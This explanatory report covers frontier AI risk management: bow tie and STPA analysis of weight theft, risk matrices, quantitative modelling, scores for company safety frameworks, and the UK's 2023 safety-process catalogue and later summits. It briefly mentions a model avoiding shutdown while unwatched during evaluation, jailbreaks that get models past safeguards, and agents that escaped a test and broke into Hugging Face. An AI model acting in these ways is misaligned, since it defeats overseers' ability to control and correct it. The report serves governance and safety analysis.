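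| Cause of theft | Chance of a serious attempt in a year (invented) | First barrier and share of attempts it stops (invented) | Second barrier and share of the remainder it stops (invented) | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses an employee's login | 50% | Physical security keys, 80% | Cap on outgoing data, 60% | 4% |
| An employee copies the weights | 10% | Approval by a second person, 50% | Cap on outgoing data, 20% | 4% |
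| An attacker tampers with a supplier's software | 20% | Checks before installation, 75% | Cap on outgoing data, 60% | 2% |

If the three causes are independent, the total chance of theft is a little under 10%. On the right side, the consequences might include criminals using the model for cyberattacks and a rival copying it. The reactive controls might be an alarm that detects large transfers and a plan for warning the government. These controls have limited effect because the company cannot recall a stolen copy.

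Koessler and Schuett recommended bow tie analysis as simple and quick, but warned that it leaves out interactions. For example, if the same administrator account controls both the security keys and the cap on outgoing data, an outsider who takes over that account to get past the keys can also remove the cap. The chance of theft by that route then rises from 4% to 10%. Koessler and Schuett also pointed out that some of these diagrams need strong protection. One example would be a diagram that shows how to steal a company's weights and marks the weakest barriers.

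System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with interactions of this kind. It treats safety as a control problem, and analysts use it to find ways a system could cause harm even if no single part breaks. They first list the losses they want to avoid and the system states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process, through which actions and with what feedback. Finally, they look for unsafe control actions, where a controller fails to act, acts in the wrong circumstances, acts too early or too late, or stops an action too soon or continues it too long.

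In the weight-theft example, an alarm reports unusual outgoing traffic. Cutting the connection would interrupt an expensive training run, and the last 30 alarms were false, so the engineer on duty waits for a manager's approval while the thief finishes copying the weights. The alarm worked and the engineer followed the procedure. In a simple bow tie, the alarm would have counted as a control. STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, it has no standard procedure, and experts dispute whether it finds more causes than older techniques or just different ones. Koessler and Schuett encouraged companies to start with a bow tie and use STPA for complex problems.

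### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

A checklist lets a company spread risk evaluation across its staff. For example, anyone who wants to copy a model's weights to a new location might have to say who will have access, how long the copy will exist and whether an outside partner will hold it. If a partner will hold it, the request could automatically go to the security team. But employees may tick the boxes without thinking, and a fixed list of questions is likely to miss unforeseen risks. Koessler and Schuett encouraged checklists, particularly for larger companies, where many small decisions can add up to a serious risk.

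A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and consequence on the other, often with five levels each. Suppose a company defines likelihood level 3 as a 5% to 20% chance per year and rates theft of its model weights at consequence level 4, "catastrophic", one step below "global". If it estimates a 10% chance of theft per year, the risk falls in the cell for likelihood 3 and consequence 4. Under the company's rule for that cell, training cannot begin until it has added safeguards.

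The result depends on how finely the company divides its risks. If it enters the three causes from the bow tie separately, their chances are 4%, 4% and 2%. Each falls in likelihood level 2, which covers 1% to 5%, and the rule for that cell requires only a review within six months. Training can then go ahead even though the overall danger is the same. Koessler and Schuett warned about this and advised companies to describe all their risks at a similar level of detail. They also noted that the consequence scale involves moral judgements, such as how to compare deaths with lasting environmental damage. They still strongly recommended risk matrices, which are easy to use and let a company compare AI catastrophes with its other risks. Where likelihood is too uncertain, they suggested rating vulnerability instead, meaning how well existing controls would hold.

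A matrix can rank risks, but someone must still decide which cells represent acceptable risks. Koessler and Schuett assumed that the company had already decided this and left the method for doing so to further research. This is a large omission, because the purpose of risk assessment is to decide whether to accept a risk. The UK government's catalogue addressed part of the question in October 2023 under the heading of risk thresholds.

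### Why companies also need model evaluations

Koessler and Schuett wrote that the ten techniques were "by no means sufficient" and that companies should also evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and propensities. They left out such evaluations because their review covered general techniques from other industries, not methods developed specifically for AI.

All ten techniques organise what people already know or believe, and nobody can work out from a diagram what a new model is able to do. In the weight-theft example, the company was guessing when it put the consequences of theft at level 4. If an evaluation finds that the model can break into well-defended computer networks, that rating looks reasonable. If the model is no more capable than ones anybody can download, the theft is mainly a commercial loss and level 2 might be enough.

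Evaluations are not enough by themselves. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves. A company can't tell from a high score on a hacking test how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack or how good the victims' defences are. It needs the score as an input, but still has to estimate likelihood and harm.

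The ten techniques can also improve the evaluations. Koessler and Schuett suggested using causal maps to find capabilities that make others possible, so that a company can test for those first. They proposed the fishbone method for planning the tests. For example, staff could ask how a model might avoid being shut down during an evaluation, and whether it is ever left unwatched, such as during a change of shift.

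By 2026, model evaluations had become one of the main inputs to risk assessments, along with incident monitoring and expert and institutional judgement (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), evaluations cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, so most tend to underestimate the worst case. A company should therefore give an alarming result much more weight than a reassuring one when it estimates a risk.

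### When to assess risks and how to act on the results

AGI companies had concentrated on assessing risks before deployment. Koessler and Schuett wanted them to assess risks continuously and to start before training, which 94% of the survey's respondents also wanted. They said a company might need a new assessment before smaller training runs, the final large run, fine-tuning and evaluations. Weight theft is a good reason to start early, because a thief can take the weights as soon as training has produced a useful model, which may be months before release.

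They also advised companies, whichever technique they use, to hire or contract experienced risk analysts, bring different departments together in workshops, and consider human and organisational causes as well as technical ones. Using a technique badly may create a false sense of security.

Their final advice was that assessments are valuable only if the results affect decisions. They suspected that companies would find it easier and cheaper to adopt the techniques than to act on the findings. They called for structures and processes to ensure that companies do act, but did not specify them. In the example, the rule that training must wait for new safeguards will work only if somebody has the authority to delay training and is willing to use it.

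### Quantitative risk modelling since 2023

Later researchers have put much more emphasis on numerical estimates. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, define risk modelling as the connected tasks of building scenarios that trace each step from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They bring back fault trees and event trees, which Koessler and Schuett had thought too simple on their own, and use them alongside bow ties and STPA. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls on its signatories to model systemic risks.

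One argument for numbers is that they can turn out to be wrong. If a company predicts that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks, it is hard to say later whether it was right, but a prediction of a tenfold increase can fail visibly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make this argument and compare AI with aviation. American regulators require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. No comparable figure exists for AI. Their method has six steps:

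1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into parts that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each part of the scenario would change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the estimates, including the experts' uncertainty, into an overall range.

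Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The basic calculation is:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To calculate the chance that an attack would succeed, they divided it into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. They assumed the attacker must complete every step, and multiplied the chances of completing each one given success at the previous step.

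A two-round Delphi study covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so a full set of answers would have required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

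Human experts were too slow and expensive to cover all nine scenarios, so the researchers also had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

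In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of autumn 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than those in the baseline. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The models are more useful for showing where experts disagree, which can be hard to see when risk is described with a word such as "significant".

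Other problems affect both qualitative and quantitative assessments. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that evidence on how well frontier AI safeguards work is severely limited, since many are new and have little real-world track record. Anyone filling in the barriers of a bow tie diagram needs this evidence. The company in the example could ask security specialists how often physical keys stop an intruder, but it would have more trouble finding out how often a new safeguard stops a user from getting help with a weapon.

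Ziosi and colleagues also describe a problem with baselines. Many companies now assess marginal risk, which is how much more risk their model poses than a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. Each company can then conclude that its new model adds only a little risk, while total risk keeps rising.

### How companies' safety policies compare with standard risk management

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by late 2025, which made it possible to compare their written plans with ordinary risk management. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) had already proposed criteria for judging such policies in September 2024, when only four companies had one.

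Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve policies on 65 criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% (the policy did not mention the practice) to 100% (the policy described it to the highest standard). The table gives the overall scores and those for the steps that Koessler and Schuett's techniques were meant to support.

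| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% |
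| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% |

No policy scored above 10% for a process to discover unknown kinds of risk, which is one purpose of scenario analysis and taxonomies. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm would be too high. Koessler and Schuett had also left the question of acceptable risk open in 2023.

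The concern that companies may not act on their risk assessment results also looks justified. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the highest score, 50%, for committing to stop development when safeguards prove inadequate. OpenAI's policy made its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

Stelling and colleagues scored published policies, not what companies do in private, so a company with good internal practices and a short document would score badly. They took their criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal, which they describe as an aspirational benchmark, and set the weights by their own judgement. Many of the criteria match practices that the GovAI survey had found popular. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, the Emirati AI company that came third. The Anthropic policy they scored dates from May 2025, and the company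 replaced it in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The results differ because Stelling and colleagues counted written commitments, not safety research or reports on individual models. Their ranking is therefore less reliable than their finding that all twelve policies share certain gaps.

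The bottom row of the table helps to explain the low scores. A company that copied the best provision from any policy on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so many companies could improve their policies by using provisions that already exist. It would score 75% on governance, for which banks and airlines offer plenty of examples, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, where Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

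## The UK government's catalogue of safety processes

In October 2023, days before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a 45-page catalogue. It opens with advice on how a company should decide which risks to accept, a question that Koessler and Schuett had left open.

### The request to companies

On 4 September, the UK government (2023) set out its aims for the summit. One was to discuss how frontier AI companies could put measures against risk into practice. That month the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, which match the catalogue's nine chapters.

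The UK government's 27 October press release named six companies that had replied. Inflection came later, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, called it "a late addition" on 31 October in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). The government wrote in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) that Donelan had approached seven companies and that all seven had published before the summit.

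The policies and the catalogue were published together, but they were not independent of each other. Officials showed the companies the catalogue before publication, and it included practices that some of them already followed. Officials also took suggestions and comments from outside organisations, including GovAI, which had run the May survey, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had tested GPT-4.

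### The nine processes

The UK government divided the nine processes into 42 practices.

| Process | Practices | From the July 2023 commitments? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | No | Decide in advance what level of risk would trigger a pause |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Yes | Let outside evaluators test a model before release |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Yes | Give governments details of a model before training starts |
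| Security controls, including securing model weights | 8 | Yes | Screen staff and contractors who have access to sensitive assets |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Yes | Publish a clear way for outsiders to report flaws |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Yes | Explore watermarks that survive attempts to remove them |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 4 | Yes | Build tools that defend against harms from the company's own systems |
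| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | No | Prepare to withdraw a model quickly |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | No | Check training data for information about making weapons |
| **Total** | **42** | | |

The number of practices is a poor guide to how much each chapter contains. Outside evaluation, for example, counts as one practice but has eight recommendations. The GovAI survey had covered the same subject in single sentences about audits and red teams.

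Even where the government started from the July commitments, it often went further. For example, the catalogue extends markers of origin to text, which the July commitments left out, although text is harder to mark. One method makes a model slightly more likely to choose certain words, so that a detector can recognise a long enough passage. Officials acknowledged that paraphrasing the text with another model could remove the pattern.

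The chapter on information sharing goes furthest beyond the July text. Before training, a company would give the relevant government authority a general description of the model, the computing power it expected to use, its plans for testing, and evidence from smaller models that the training run was safe enough. It would report again at each testing checkpoint and before release. The experts in the GovAI survey had been fairly unenthusiastic about this kind of notice, so the catalogue included more than the practices they liked best.

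The government's advice on vulnerabilities drew on the software industry's "bug bounties", which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Software companies often publish a flaw after a delay, which pressures them to fix it first. This works less well for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The developer may not know how to fix the underlying weakness, so publishing it could help attackers for a long time. Officials suggested that companies decide in advance who should learn about each type of flaw, and that they accept reports about bias and poor performance as well as security.

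The misuse chapter mainly concerns models that customers reach through an API, where the developer can see how they are used. A company could filter requests and answers, check the identity of customers who want riskier access, and restrict people who repeatedly trigger the filters. It should also let them appeal, since a safety researcher or someone seeking help with self-harm may trigger the same filters as an attacker. A company can't use most of these measures once it has published a model's weights.

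The last chapter deals with training data. A company could search its data for material that might make a model more dangerous, remove it, and let outsiders inspect what remains. Officials warned that a model may still work out or discover the removed information, so they treated removal as an extra layer of defence.

### Responsible capability scaling

Responsible capability scaling means deciding, before a more capable model exists, what level of risk would change a company's plans and what the company would do then. The main steps are:

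1. Assess the risks before developing a model, before deploying it, and after substantial changes such as giving it new tools.
2. Set risk thresholds, meaning levels of risk that trigger particular actions.
3. Commit to specific safeguards for each threshold.
4. Once the safeguards are in place, assess the risk that remains.
5. Pause development or restrict access if the model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

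To set a threshold, a company first identifies an outcome it wants to avoid. The government's example was releasing a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. People can disagree about what "significantly" means, so the company also needs to specify which observations would show that a model has reached the threshold. Officials wanted these to be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree.

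To take an invented example, a company might build 20 simulated office networks and decide that a model reaches its cyberattack threshold when it breaks into 10 of them without help. That threshold is easy to check, but a model that breaks into fewer than 10 might still write excellent phishing emails. The government thought companies were unlikely to find tests that would reliably detect every identified risk, and advised them to also consider expert forecasts, unexpected findings and information from other developers. Companies would also refine their thresholds over time. The catalogue has no separate rule for loosening a threshold, though the government suggested publishing thresholds and consulting outsiders about them.

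A company may also pass a threshold without noticing, because a model keeps improving between tests. The government's remedy was a buffer, a lower threshold that triggers action early. If the company's models have never gained more than three networks between tests, it could set the buffer at seven. A model that scores six, just below the buffer, should then score no more than nine at the next test. Without a buffer, the company might carry on after a score of nine and find that the model scores 12 at the next test. The buffer fails if a model suddenly improves by more than any earlier model did.

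The company agrees its safeguards in advance so that it can act at once and others can check whether it did. The safeguards it needs depend on its next step, which the catalogue divides into further training, internal use, public release through an API, adding tools or internet access, and irreversible steps such as open-sourcing. In the example, the company might need stronger security before its own staff use the model, because someone could steal it at that stage. It might need filters and identity checks before an API release. Those measures wouldn't justify open-sourcing the model, since users could remove the filters and the company could not recall the copies. The government generally advised releasing models in small or reversible ways first.

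Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Suppose a company has done everything it promised, but red teamers can still get useful help with an attack in one of every 50 attempts. The company still has to decide whether that is good enough. The government suggested using acceptance criteria, such as "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard familiar from British safety law. This standard leaves a lot to judgement, because the company must decide which further safeguards would be practicable, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

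The catalogue also contains no figure for acceptable risk, so a company could follow it closely and still choose a threshold that most people would find reckless. In *Responsible Scaling*, which compares Anthropic's scaling policy with the UK guidance, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for a figure in other industries. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, the maximum tolerated frequency in the literature ranged from one event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. IAPS recommended that a government or industry body eventually standardise how companies define their thresholds.

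Preparing to pause includes the administrative work of warning customers that they may lose access and planning how to limit the disruption. This matters because a company that has promised uninterrupted service will find it harder to withdraw a model. The catalogue supplied some administrative details that the GovAI survey's statement on pausing had not covered.

To make somebody answerable for these decisions, the government also suggested that the board approve the scaling policy, that named individuals be responsible for key decisions, and that outsiders verify that the company follows the policy. A company would tell the relevant government authority when a model reached a threshold, and again before deployment, once it had added safeguards and assessed the remaining risk.

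Soares thought most of the government's requests were fine but objected to the basic idea of this one. It would have companies keep scaling up unless they found a reason to stop, whereas he wanted them to stay where they were unless they had a strong reason to go further. He also asked what would happen if leading companies could not proceed safely while smaller research groups were close behind. Soares favoured an indefinite halt to progress toward AGI, so few company policies could have satisfied him. But the smaller groups are a problem for anyone who relies on pauses, and the catalogue, which was addressed to individual companies, has no plan for them.

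He also wanted independent risk assessment. The catalogue includes outside tests and audits, but the company performs the overall assessment and may take a model's potential benefits into account. MIRI proposed a panel of independent actuaries who would estimate the risk from each company separately from the value of its products.

### What to test, and when

The results of model evaluations help a company to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. The government listed four things to test for:

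- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, deceiving or manipulating people, and helping users to obtain biological, chemical or radiological weapons.
- **Lack of controllability**, meaning a tendency to use capabilities in ways that neither the developer nor the user wants.
- **Societal harms**, such as biased or discriminatory output.
- **Weak security**, including whether attackers can tamper with the model's training data or steal the model.

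The boundary between the first two is not entirely clear. The government gave autonomous replication as its example of a controllability problem, yet described it as a capability. ARC had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate when given that task, but finding out whether it would do so unprompted requires a different test. A company that ran only ARC's kind of test could report that it had covered controllability without learning much about the model's tendencies.

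The catalogue spreads testing across a model's life, and each round of tests informs different decisions:

| Stage | What the company tests | What the results can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Earlier or similar models, to see how capabilities grow with size | Risk assessment of the planned model |
| During training and fine-tuning | The unfinished model, at checkpoints chosen in advance | Whether to pause or adjust training |
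| Before deployment | The finished model, more intensively if the release is riskier | Whether and how to release it |
| After deployment | The released model, at regular intervals and after major updates | Whether to improve safeguards, tighten security, limit access or return to an earlier version |

A company can predict a model's abilities before training it by training several smaller models and looking for a trend in their test results. If each larger model in the series breaks into more of the simulated networks, the company can estimate how many the next one will break into. It can then compare that forecast with the results at the first checkpoint. A large difference would be a sign that the company understands the new model less well than it thought.

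Businesses that build products on a model would run their own tests, using information from the developer. A general test of a chatbot won't show how the chatbot behaves in a hospital's appointment system, for example.

The companies had already promised in July to test their models before major releases. The catalogue added the other three stages and told companies to have processes for responding to the results.

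### Access for outside evaluators

The government wanted independent evaluators involved throughout a model's life, and especially before release. It set out what a company should give them:

- **Enough time**, with more for models that are riskier or harder to test.
- **The ability to fine-tune the model.** If someone steals or publishes the weights, others can train the model further, so evaluators need to see what further training can bring out.
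- **Versions without safeguards.** A model that refuses to explain an attack may still know how to carry it out, and users may find a way around the refusal.
- **Related models and internal measurements**, which help evaluators to forecast how capabilities will grow.
- **Every part of the deployed system, where possible.** A product may combine the main model with filters, a user interface and web browsing. A red team can't find all the weaknesses in a filter it has never seen.
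- **Freedom to share and discuss results**, with some restrictions.

ARC had tested GPT-4 on much worse terms than those in the catalogue. It could not fine-tune the model, did not have access to the released version and had no right to publish. An evaluator with the access described in the catalogue could have addressed OpenAI's two main reservations about ARC's result. The catalogue also linked outside tests to decisions about release, which ARC's exercise had not done.

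An evaluator who downloads a model becomes another target for thieves, so the government advised companies to keep the weights on their own systems unless they could be sure that a transfer was secure. Evaluators could work through an interface, undergo identity checks or receive marked copies that a company could trace if they leaked. Tests related to national security might require a secure site and officials with security clearance. These precautions make evaluation slower and more expensive, and a company could use them as an excuse to offer less access.

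A company might stop evaluators from sharing proprietary information, information that could cause substantial harm, or findings that would harm competition. These concerns are reasonable, but the restrictions are broad because test results for an unreleased model are almost always commercially sensitive. The government did not say who should settle disputes over whether an evaluator may publish, and it set no minimum time for tests. It also did not say who should choose the evaluators, though it wanted companies to limit conflicts of interest "as far as practically possible".

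Both the public and experts supported the general idea of independent testing. In a nine-country survey that the government published with the catalogue, support for having independent experts test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. Respondents did not have to choose between an evaluator with full access and one limited to a week and a restricted interface, which is the kind of choice a company faces.

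### A menu with caveats

The catalogue had no legal force. The government wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and that companies were best placed to decide which measures applied to them. It also recommended that readers seek legal advice before adopting any. This voluntary approach was consistent with the government's White Paper of March 2023, which left existing regulators to apply broad principles and avoided new rules for AI developers. Officials had a very small number of companies in mind and did not want to burden smaller businesses with measures meant for the most capable models.

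Many recommendations in the catalogue begin with a command, such as "Give external evaluators sufficient time", but the explanation often switches to "may" or "could". A company can therefore answer a campaigner who quotes the command by quoting the explanation. The government described the document as merely setting out the available measures, although it proposed two processes, on misuse and training data, in addition to the July commitments.

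Some of the catalogue's 42 practices were already in use, and others were only ideas from universities and civil society. The catalogue rarely marks which are which, so a reader could easily take them all for standard industry practice, even though some had hardly been tried.

Officials acknowledged that the field was immature, writing that some measures "may ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable". Many properties of models had no accepted evaluation method, and it was unclear how far the existing methods could be trusted. Officials also described the market for third-party audits as "nascent" and knew of no marker for AI-generated content that could not be circumvented. These caveats matter when judging the apparent agreement among the 2023 lists. The UK government supported model evaluations, as nearly every expert in the GovAI survey had, but doubted that the available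 tests could do everything a scaling policy would need.

The catalogue had political weight despite having no legal force. Donelan had made the request publicly, and the government's website listed the policies together, so anyone could see if a company had avoided one of the nine areas. The catalogue was also detailed enough for outsiders to score the companies' policies against it, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence did.

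### The Bletchley summit

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit. In the Bletchley Declaration, twenty-eight countries and the European Union recognised the risks of frontier AI and committed to work together to understand them.

Donelan chaired a roundtable on what developers should do to scale capability responsibly. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants thought companies had made significant progress on their policies but needed to improve them within "months, not years". They considered company policies "just the baseline" and not a substitute for government standards and regulation. This position is stronger than the catalogue's, although the government published the summary as chair of the summit and not as UK policy. Participants still disagreed about how far anyone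 should scale up AI capabilities.

Outside testing made the most practical progress. On 2 November, a number of countries and frontier AI companies agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release, according to the chair's statement from the UK government. A week earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that the UK would set up an AI Safety Institute, which could do some of this testing. The institute would be an outside evaluator, and the catalogue had already described how companies should treat one. The agreement was voluntary, so the institute depended on companies for access.

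### What became of the catalogue

The government soon described the document more confidently. On 27 October it had said that best practices for frontier AI safety did not yet exist. Thirteen days later, in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written statement to Parliament, ministers said they had published the catalogue "to share best practice" on developing AI safely. They also presented the companies' policies as a response to the catalogue, but the companies had been responding to Donelan's request, since the first six policies came out on the same day as the catalogue.

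In February 2024 the UK government described the catalogue as a good basis for later frameworks, at home and abroad. It wrote that every country would eventually need some binding rules for AI, but that legislating too early could fail to address the risks or hold back innovation. Before legislating, it wanted evidence that voluntary measures were inadequate and confidence that new rules would reduce risk without too much damage to innovation and competition. It also planned to study the question "At what stage could it be necessary to pause model development?", which the catalogue, four months earlier, had told companies to answer for themselves.

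The same document promised an updated version of the catalogue by the end of 2024. The original had said it would need regular updates because the field was changing so quickly. No updated version appears on the catalogue's UK government web page, where the only entry in the update log is for publication on 27 October 2023. This may be partly because Sunak's government lost office in July 2024.

The government continued its work on safety processes through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more had joined by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining when severe risks would be intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model, TechRepublic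 reported in *AI Seoul Summit*. The central idea of responsible capability scaling, which the government had presented as one option in its catalogue, thus became a voluntary promise. The government updated the page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025 to add more companies.

The AI Safety Institute and GovAI then organised a meeting for about 100 invited experts in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2024, on how to design these frameworks and put them into practice. The institute announced it in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. The closest thing to a new edition of the catalogue was *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), from the same institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. It summarised current thinking among companies, governments and researchers under three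 headings: identifying and assessing risk, reducing it, and governance. These cover much the same ground as the catalogue's chapter on responsible capability scaling, but Buhl and colleagues presented their paper as guidance for the Seoul commitments, not as the promised update.

In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark said in a written parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the government expected companies to stand by their Seoul commitments and that the AI Security Institute was discussing the frameworks with all major developers. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether the government still thought voluntary commitments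 were sufficient or was considering new legal requirements (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

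## Four readings of the agreement

A majority of the experts in the GovAI survey supported 49 of its 50 practices, and the UK government included many of the same ideas in its catalogue. People have drawn four different conclusions from this. Some think the agreement was real and gave researchers a basis for further work. Others think it was agreement only in principle, that it came from too narrow a group, or that it left out the most important things.

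Only the survey paper and two later reviewers discussed the survey itself. The campaigners who complained of a narrow circle were objecting to the guest list of the UK summit, and Nate Soares was commenting on what the UK government had asked of companies. The campaigners' and Soares's arguments also apply to the survey, with some adjustment.

### A foundation for later work

Schuett and colleagues suspected that their survey's abstract wording had raised the level of agreement, and they were content with that. Whether companies should commission audits and how an audit should work are separate questions, and people who try to settle both at once may settle neither. If 50 of 51 experts already want audits, researchers can stop defending the idea and start designing them. Schuett and colleagues wrote that practices with broad support could then be "made concrete, developed, and enshrined".

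Schuett and colleagues had particular uses in mind for the list. A company could use it to find practices it lacked and decide what to do about them. OpenAI had announced plans for third-party audits, and the result might encourage it to carry them out. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were writing risk management standards for the EU's proposed AI Act. Schuett and colleagues thought these should cover risk assessment before training, and pointed out that the draft law's article on risk management did not explicitly mention a chief risk officer or a board risk committee.

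Schuett and colleagues also found the weaker results useful as a guide to further research. For example, they wanted later studies to find out why so many respondents were unsure about notifying other labs. They wrote that the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice were "still very much up for debate".

*On the UK Summit*, a commentary on the Bletchley meeting, made a similar case for the government's request to companies. It called the published policies "an excellent development" because outsiders could now see which companies were behaving responsibly, press the others to improve, and ask governments to deal with whatever was missing. Publishing even a poor policy helps with this, because critics can quote it.

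This view of the agreement is hard to refute because it is modest, but Schuett and colleagues did not always keep to it. They also wrote that their findings suggested AGI companies needed to improve their risk management. A reviewer quoted by Reinstein and Pacchiardi did not dispute the claim but found it difficult to see how anyone could reach it from the survey's results. The objection is fair, because respondents rated what companies should do, and showing that a company falls short also requires knowing what it does. Schuett and colleagues had searched for public information on companies' practices and found, for instance, no AGI company with a chief risk officer, but they could check only the practices that companies had disclosed.

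### Agreement in principle

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes evaluations of research, commissioned this reviewer and one other to assess the survey. It published both reviews anonymously on 27 May 2025. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, reported that both reviewers, despite their criticisms, rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy. They also disclosed a minor conflict of interest in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the review commissioned for applied and policy research.

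In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the reviewer named two main limitations. Safety-minded people may have made up too much of the sample, and agreement with an abstract statement is a poor guide to what happens in practice. Few people would object to a statement like "AGI labs should conduct pre-deployment risk assessments". The reviewer argued that respondents could agree with most of the list without facing the trade-offs of real governance. The reviewer also asked whether they would still support red teaming or third-party audits "if they significantly delayed product releases".

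In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a model in June, but its auditors ask for ten more weeks, which would delay the release until August. A rival plans to release its own model in July. Of two experts who strongly agreed that companies should commission audits before deployment, one might want the company to wait, while the other might want it to cut the audit to two weeks and release on time. The survey statement rules out releasing the model before the audit, but it is compatible with both positions. The difference between two weeks and ten may determine whether the auditors find anything.

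The second reviewer made a related point, that agreement with a practice "could indicate a host of different things", and wanted Schuett and colleagues to include this caveat when stating their results. They had discussed it among the paper's limitations, but the abstract gives the 98% figure without it, so a policymaker with time for only the first page would miss it.

Schuett and colleagues do not seem to have published a response to the reviews. But they conceded much of the criticism in advance in their 2023 paper, which recommends further studies of why experts support each practice and what concerns they have about implementing it. They and the reviewers therefore agree fairly closely on what the survey measured, but differ over how prominently to state it.

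The strong support for pausing when a company finds "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" could also count in favor of the survey's interpretation, since a pause would clearly set a company back. But each respondent could decide what "sufficiently" meant, and those who worked at AGI companies were less enthusiastic than the rest (a mean of 1.4 against 1.9), though the difference was not statistically significant.

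Reinstein concluded in an August 2025 post that somebody should run a similar survey with more care over the sample and the questions.

### Agreement within a narrow circle

The reviewer who asked about delays also doubted that the respondents were typical. Many worked at AGI companies, and the reviewer thought the sample might be mostly people already inclined to endorse strict safety rules.

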